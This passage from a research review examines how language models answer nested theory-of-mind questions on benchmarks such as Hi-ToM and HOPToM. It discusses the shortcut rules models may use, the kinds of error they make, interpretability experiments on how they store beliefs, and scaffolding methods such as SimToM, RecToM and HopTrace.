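| Containers | Order | Random container | Random named person | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2nd | 33% | 67% | 66% |
| 3 | 3rd | 33% | 56% | 58% |
| 4 | 2nd | 25% | 63% | 66% |
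| 4 | 3rd | 25% | 50% | 56% |

The network does little better than a respondent who understands only first-order beliefs. On second-order questions with three containers and evenly drawn names, always choosing the first name would score 73% to 84%, which is higher than the network's score in five of the six settings.

The largest network, with 1.1B parameters, scored above 80% at both orders. These scores are harder to explain as random guessing among the names, particularly at the third order. To attribute them to nested reasoning, Wang and Wang would first need to compare them with the scores that simple rules for choosing a name would get.

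### What a high score after training can establish

A high score after training shows that a model of that size can produce the right answers, and that a few thousand examples contain enough information to solve most of the test.

Training a model on a benchmark can't show how it gets its answers if a simple rule gives the same ones. One such rule is the earliest-leaver rule, which gives the object's location at the time the first of the named characters left. A model that uses this rule may still have theory of mind, because the rule follows from correct reasoning about who saw what, and a person who noticed it would sensibly use it too. To tell whether a model is using the rule or reasoning about each character's beliefs, researchers need stories in which the rule gives the wrong answer.

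The earliest-leaver rule can fail when a story includes secret observation. Suppose Sam leaves the room while the duck is in the bucket, then watches through the window as Amy moves it to her backpack. Where does Sam think Amy thinks the duck is? The rule gives the bucket, but the correct answer is the backpack. ExploreToM can generate such stories, but Sclar and colleagues left them out of their training set, so a model trained on that set would first see them in the test.

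## Which errors models make and where they arise

When GPT-4 got a nested question in Hi-ToM wrong, it had often answered an easier question instead. Yinghui He and colleagues compared its answers to higher-order questions with its answer to the first-order question about the same story. The table shows how often these answers matched, and how often the correct answers match.

| Order | GPT-4 repeats its first-order answer | Correct answers match | Difference |
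|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 30.9% | 41.5 points |
| 3 | 64.6% | 20.9% | 43.7 points |
| 4 | 59.8% | 22.2% | 37.6 points |

If GPT-4's first-order answers were all correct, the last column shows the minimum share of answers that were wrong repeats. GPT-4 got nearly 80% of the fourth-order questions wrong, so on this assumption repeats make up about half to three quarters of those errors.

Hi-ToM's first-order question is about the last person in the chain, so repeating its answer to a higher-order question leaves out everyone else. For example, if the question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Emma thinks the pear is, the repeated answer is where Emma thinks it is.

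GPT-4 and Claude-instant were both biased towards the first and last containers in long stories. This bias could produce some of the same repeats, because it will often lead a model to give the same answer to several questions about one story, regardless of the names in the questions.

### Five kinds of mistake

He and colleagues also read 300 step-by-step responses, half from GPT-4 and half from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They describe the five most common kinds of mistake:

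- Insufficient reasoning depth: the model skips people in the chain. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 chose the green box because Jack last saw it there.
- Commonsense errors: the response contradicts everyday knowledge. He and colleagues suspect that the models have this knowledge but fail to apply it.
- Hallucinations: the model invents facts. In one story Benjamin sees a cat, and GPT-4 supposed that he had lied about it to distract everyone from a secret plan.
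- Temporal ignorance: the model confuses the order of events.
- Spurious causal inference: the model connects unrelated facts. Carter privately tells Emma where the tomato is, and GPT-4 reasoned that she has no reason to doubt him because nobody else can hear.

GPT-4 rarely invented information or inferred false causes, errors that were much more common in GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. Both models still skipped people, confused the order of events and made commonsense errors. In the carrot example, GPT-4 gave the belief of the first person named, whereas a repeated first-order answer gives the belief of the last. GPT-4 could apparently drop names from either end of the chain.

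He and colleagues' categories may describe how models justified their wrong answers rather than what caused them, because the printed prompt required models to answer before explaining.

### Can models tell how deep a question is?

A model might drop names because it fails to identify how many layers the question has. To test this separately from reasoning about the beliefs themselves, Wagner and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 100 questions each from Hi-ToM and FANToM and asked only for each question's order, or number of layers.

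On Hi-ToM, GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the correct theory-of-mind order 43% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 81% and GPT-4o 92%, which rose to 100% with chain-of-thought prompting. On FANToM, GPT-4o scored 86% without chain-of-thought prompting and 92% with it, though some of FANToM's order labels are debatable. All of these scores were the same whether or not the model could see the story.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in working out the beliefs. The result makes miscounting the layers an unlikely cause of GPT-4o's errors. But Hi-ToM's questions contain one "think" or "thinks" for each layer, so a model can get the order right by counting verbs. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know a question has four layers and still not use all four.

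### Shallow answers in 2026

Newer models still often skip layers of belief. You et al. examined the wrong answers of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on HOPToM's certified questions, where each prefix depends on its own event. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were the correct answer to a shorter prefix. In the pear story, a model would make this error if it answered the question about Isabella, Aiden and Emma with where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the last person's own belief, as GPT-4's repeated answers did in 2023.

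The fourth-order percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A fourth-order question has three shorter prefixes, which can have three different answers. HOPToM's multiple-choice version lists five wrong answers for each question, all taken from the story, so a model that picked one of the five at random could match a shorter prefix up to 60% of the time, more often than Qwen did. To show that the models answered a shallower question, You and colleagues needed to find out which part of the story each answer came from.

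### Hiding one paragraph at a time

A language model's attention mechanism lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. You and colleagues blocked this connection between one paragraph of the story and the tokens of the question and answer. They then measured how much less probable the model's original answer became:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{whole story})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{one paragraph hidden})}.$$

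A result of 0 means hiding the paragraph made no difference, and a result of 12 means it made the answer about 160,000 times less probable. The table gives the average for answers without written reasoning.

| Answer given | What the researchers hid | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | the event that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | all the events that settle shorter prefixes | 1.2 | 0.25 |
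| Correct | the same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, but right for a shorter prefix | the event that settles that prefix | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, but right for a shorter prefix | the event that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The bottom two rows cover 214 wrong answers from Gemma and 187 from Qwen. In 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's, the paragraph describing the event behind the shorter prefix had a larger effect than any other paragraph. The event the model should have used had almost no effect.

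Part of this result is unsurprising, because if only one paragraph mentions the blue crate, hiding it will make "the blue crate" improbable however the model arrived at that answer. The last row is more informative. If the model had been weighing the two events against each other, hiding the right one should have made its wrong answer more probable. That probability barely rose, so these errors look like confident answers to a different question.

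You et al. also found that correct answers depend on about one paragraph, however many separate events lie behind the question. A careful reasoner could show the same pattern, so this doesn't establish that the models skip the intermediate layers when they answer correctly. In the pear story, for example, hiding Isabella's move removes a wrong candidate from the question about what Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Emma thinks, but the answer is still the suitcase. The block also covers only the question and answer tokens, so the models could still use information from a hidden paragraph that they had already carried into later parts of the story.

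In another test, You and colleagues used pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. They copied the model's internal activity at a single token from one question to the other and checked whether the answer changed. Information about the changed person travelled straight from that person's name to the end of the question, with little passing through the other two names. This happened at similar depths in the network for all three positions in the chain.

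This suggests that the models collect the names side by side instead of building one person's view inside another's. You et al. caution that this result doesn't rule out nested representations during the computation. They ran these tests on only two open models, which rarely answer certified questions correctly unless a simpler question has the same answer.

### How a model stores and looks up a belief

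*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) proposes a mechanism for simpler belief questions. According to the description in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model works out a character's belief when a question asks for it, rather than in advance. The model looks back at the action the character observed, and what the character could see determines what the model retrieves.

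Steele and colleagues found behaviour that fits this account. In their stories, two people paint a cup different colours, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The shallow errors on HOPToM could come from lookbacks that retrieve the event for too short a chain, but neither study tests this.

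Steele and colleagues then looked for what distinguishes a belief from a fact inside the model. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." As in the experiment with names, they copied part of the internal activity from one text to another, but they first searched for the smallest part that would change the answer. They found two components with different functions:

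- The value slot holds the colour. Copying it makes the model answer with the colour from the other text, whether the question is about Anna's belief or about the actual cup.
- The router determines which of the two the model reports. Copying it switches the answer between Anna's blue and the real red, and does not bring in a colour from the other text.

Both results held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models. The slot doesn't distinguish beliefs from facts, so a model that stores both colours correctly can still output the wrong one.

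Steele and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses the same slot for first-order and second-order beliefs. The slot they found with first-order questions controlled second-order answers at 90% of its usual strength, and the slot they found with second-order questions controlled first-order answers at full strength. But the model could probably answer the test questions without representing a second-order belief. In their standard example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The answer is the same as what Ben thinks, so a model that ignored Anna would naturally use the same slot for both kinds of question.

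A deception story with three different colours avoids this problem, because the nested belief differs from the first-order one. Steele and colleagues used this story with Qwen2.5-14B and found that nested questions have their own router. Copying the first-order router had no effect on these questions. The two experiments suggest that the model stores values the same way at both orders but needs a separate mechanism to select the nested one. Each result comes from one model, and the researchers call both preliminary.

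They also found that a model may need prompting to use an ability it already has. Before instruction training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 9% of the second-order questions about the cup correctly, usually giving the real colour. When the prompt walked it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief, it got nearly all of them right. Because the model could still answer correctly while ignoring Anna, this is stronger evidence that it had an unused ability to report a false belief than that it had one to track a belief about another belief.

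### Taking over part of the work

Researchers have built several aids that do part of the reasoning for the model. If accuracy rises when an aid takes over one step, the model was probably weak at that step.

The earliest of them is SymbolicToM, from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* by Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023). It keeps graphs of what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters, so the model doesn't have to track them. SimToM, from *Think Twice* by Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024), uses two prompts. The model first cuts the story down to the events the character being asked about could observe, then answers from the shortened version.

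In RecToM, from *Mind the Perspective*, the model rewrites each sentence of the story as a simple fact, and a program updates a list of where everything is. The model then decides which moments the first person in the chain of beliefs could observe. The method fills the gaps with what that person last knew, and the result becomes the story for the next person. After the last person, the nested question has become a plain question about where the object is.

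| Method | What the method takes over | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|
| SymbolicToM | tracking everyone's beliefs | answers the question |
| SimToM | hiding what a character missed | decides what that is, then answers |
| TimeToM | finding the events that everyone in the chain witnessed | lists what each person witnessed, then answers a first-order question |
| RecToM | building the views in order and updating the facts | decides who could observe what and how claims change beliefs |
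| HopTrace | answering the question | records who knew what |

*Mind the Perspective* compared three of these methods with chain-of-thought prompting on 80 Hi-ToM questions per order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for GPT-5.4 and then for Gemma 4 26B.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 88.8 / 93.8 | 60.0 / 65.0 | 68.8 / 62.5 | 71.3 / 58.8 |
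| SimToM | 92.5 / 91.3 | 88.8 / 81.3 | 87.5 / 73.8 | 80.0 / 73.8 |
| TimeToM | 92.5 / 70.0 | 90.0 / 60.0 | 87.5 / 63.8 | 81.3 / 60.0 |
| RecToM | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97.5 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4's accuracy falls sharply at the second order and then stops falling, as expected if the later layers of a Hi-ToM question rarely affect the answer. SimToM recovers most of the second-order loss just by removing events from the story, which looks like strong evidence that GPT-5.4's problem was keeping track of who saw what.

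But the gain may be specific to Hi-ToM. In its stories without claims, the earliest-leaver rule means that if the story is cut down to what everyone in the chain saw, it ends with the answer. On HOPToM, where people can watch in secret, You and colleagues found that SimToM averaged about 50% over all questions, while chain-of-thought prompting averaged 55%.

RecToM's near-perfect scores are hard to compare with the lower scores You and colleagues measured on the full set of Hi-ToM questions. Even with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini 3 Flash's scores in the two studies differ by 22 points.

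The comparisons within *Mind the Perspective* avoid this problem because they use the same questions throughout. Hi-ToM accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points when the model, rather than the program, updated the list of facts. It fell by 4 to 11 points when the model had no list and worked from the events alone. So the models could keep a list up to date, but did worse when they had to reconstruct the current situation from a series of events.

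### HopTrace: the model records, a program answers

You and colleagues designed HopTrace to handle what one person knows about another's knowledge. OpenToM's duck story, in which Sam secretly watches Amy move a duck from a bucket to her backpack, shows how it works:

1. The model reads the story once and writes a record for each event that changed a belief. For the move, it records that the duck is in the backpack, that Amy and Sam both believe this, and that Sam knows Amy knows but not the reverse.
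2. A program splits the question into prefixes. "Where does Amy think Sam thinks the duck is?" has two: Amy alone, and Amy and Sam.
3. For each prefix, the program searches the records from the latest to the earliest and stops at the first one that fits. For Amy alone, that is the move. For Amy and Sam, it passes over the move and finds the earlier moment when both noticed the duck in the bucket.
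4. It gives the location from the record for the full chain, "the bucket", and lists the records it used.

The program runs a new search for each prefix, so a mistake about one prefix does not carry over to the next. One set of records is also enough to answer every question about the story, and uses about 4,200 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the certified narrative questions for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without extended reasoning.

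| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

HopTrace does no better than TimeToM at the second order, but it beats the best alternative by 22 points at the fourth and 38.5 at the fifth. Its accuracy doesn't fall beyond the second order, and among the nested orders it is highest at the fifth. This is possible because the program handles a chain of five names as reliably as a chain of two. The answer to a certified fifth-order question also comes from one of the earliest events in the story, which may be easier to record because fewer people have left or missed anything by then.

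HopTrace also removes the usual advantage of easier questions. From the second order up, it scored about 73% on certified questions and 68% on the controls. The controls allow a simpler solution, but the program doesn't benefit because it never takes shortcuts.

To see which parts matter, You and colleagues changed one at a time and tested all 900 narrative questions, including the controls:

| Change | Average loss |
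|---|---|
| Records list who knew about an event, but not who knew about whose knowledge | 23.5 points |
| The program steps back through one person's belief at a time instead of searching afresh for each prefix | 39.9 points |
| The model applies the search rules itself | 20.4 points |

The largest drop shows that the program needs the right procedure, but it reveals little about the models. The drop from letting the models apply the rules is more useful for diagnosis because it varied widely between them. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%.

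You et al. also gave the program correct records for the 90 questions in their ten original stories, and accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. A perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the program follows the same rules that define the right answers. But the test does show that, for these questions, mistakes in the model-written records caused the entire 27-point loss.

### Right answers with wrong beliefs

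Models also often make mistakes about who knows what when they only have to write beliefs down. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list what each character believes in 895 stories from ToMBench, including beliefs about other characters. In a separate task, the models labelled 22,343 beliefs from a reference list. The labels include the belief's order, who has access to the information, and whether the story states the belief or only implies it.

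The table gives results for five of the ten models. The first column is an F1 score, multiplied by 100, for how well the model's list matched the reference list. The other columns are percentages of correct labels or answers. The last column covers ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories.

| Model | Beliefs listed | Label: order | Label: access | Label: stated or implied | Ordinary questions |
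|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 96.2 | 66.9 | 89.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.0 | 96.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 53.5 | 97.3 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.1 | 92.7 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 73.4 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

The larger models label order almost perfectly but get about 30% of the access labels wrong. The order result fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that models can recognise depth. But about 90% of the entries are plain facts or first-order beliefs, so the order score is weak evidence about deeper nesting. Models also listed facts about the world more reliably than characters' beliefs, so part of the difficulty arises before any nesting.

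The ordinary questions didn't always reveal these mistakes. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent. Of the nine models Bawatneh and colleagues compared, Gemma-3 27B had the second-best list of beliefs but the worst score on the ordinary questions.

The list scores depend heavily on the grader. GPT-5 decided whether two beliefs meant the same thing, and replacing it with Llama-3.3 70B raised scores by 14 to 19 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference beliefs and labels. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 94% of the time in a trial on 21 other stories, so errors in the reference probably explain only a small part of the 30% error rate on access.

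### Missing reasoning or poor bookkeeping?

These failures may occur because models cannot reason about nested beliefs, or because they can but lose track of who saw what and pick the wrong event.

HopTrace suggests that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 make errors because they keep poor records of who knew what. Both models could apply the search rules to their own records almost as well as a program could, so they can handle a long chain of names once they have written down who knew what. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did much worse when they had to apply the rules themselves than when a program did, so poor record-keeping doesn't fully explain their errors.

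But keeping such records already requires some theory of mind. To record the duck story correctly, a model has to recognize that Sam knows what Amy did and that Amy doesn't know he knows, which is a belief about a belief. Qwen3-32B often left these details out. HopTrace raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the full benchmark only from 25.3% to 38.7%, while Gemma 4 31B's rose from 33.2% to 67.7%. HopTrace can help a model extend second-order facts to four or five layers, but the model has to identify those facts itself.

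You et al. also gave the models a procedure that they hadn't used unprompted. Following written rules for a fifth-order question is easier than recognising that such rules are needed, and only that recognition would help a model facing the same problem in a conversation.

A more direct test would give the models correct records without the search rules and measure whether accuracy still fell with order. If it did, the models would be failing at nested reasoning itself, because they would have all the evidence. You et al. tested correct records only with the program, so their results don't show whether this is the case.
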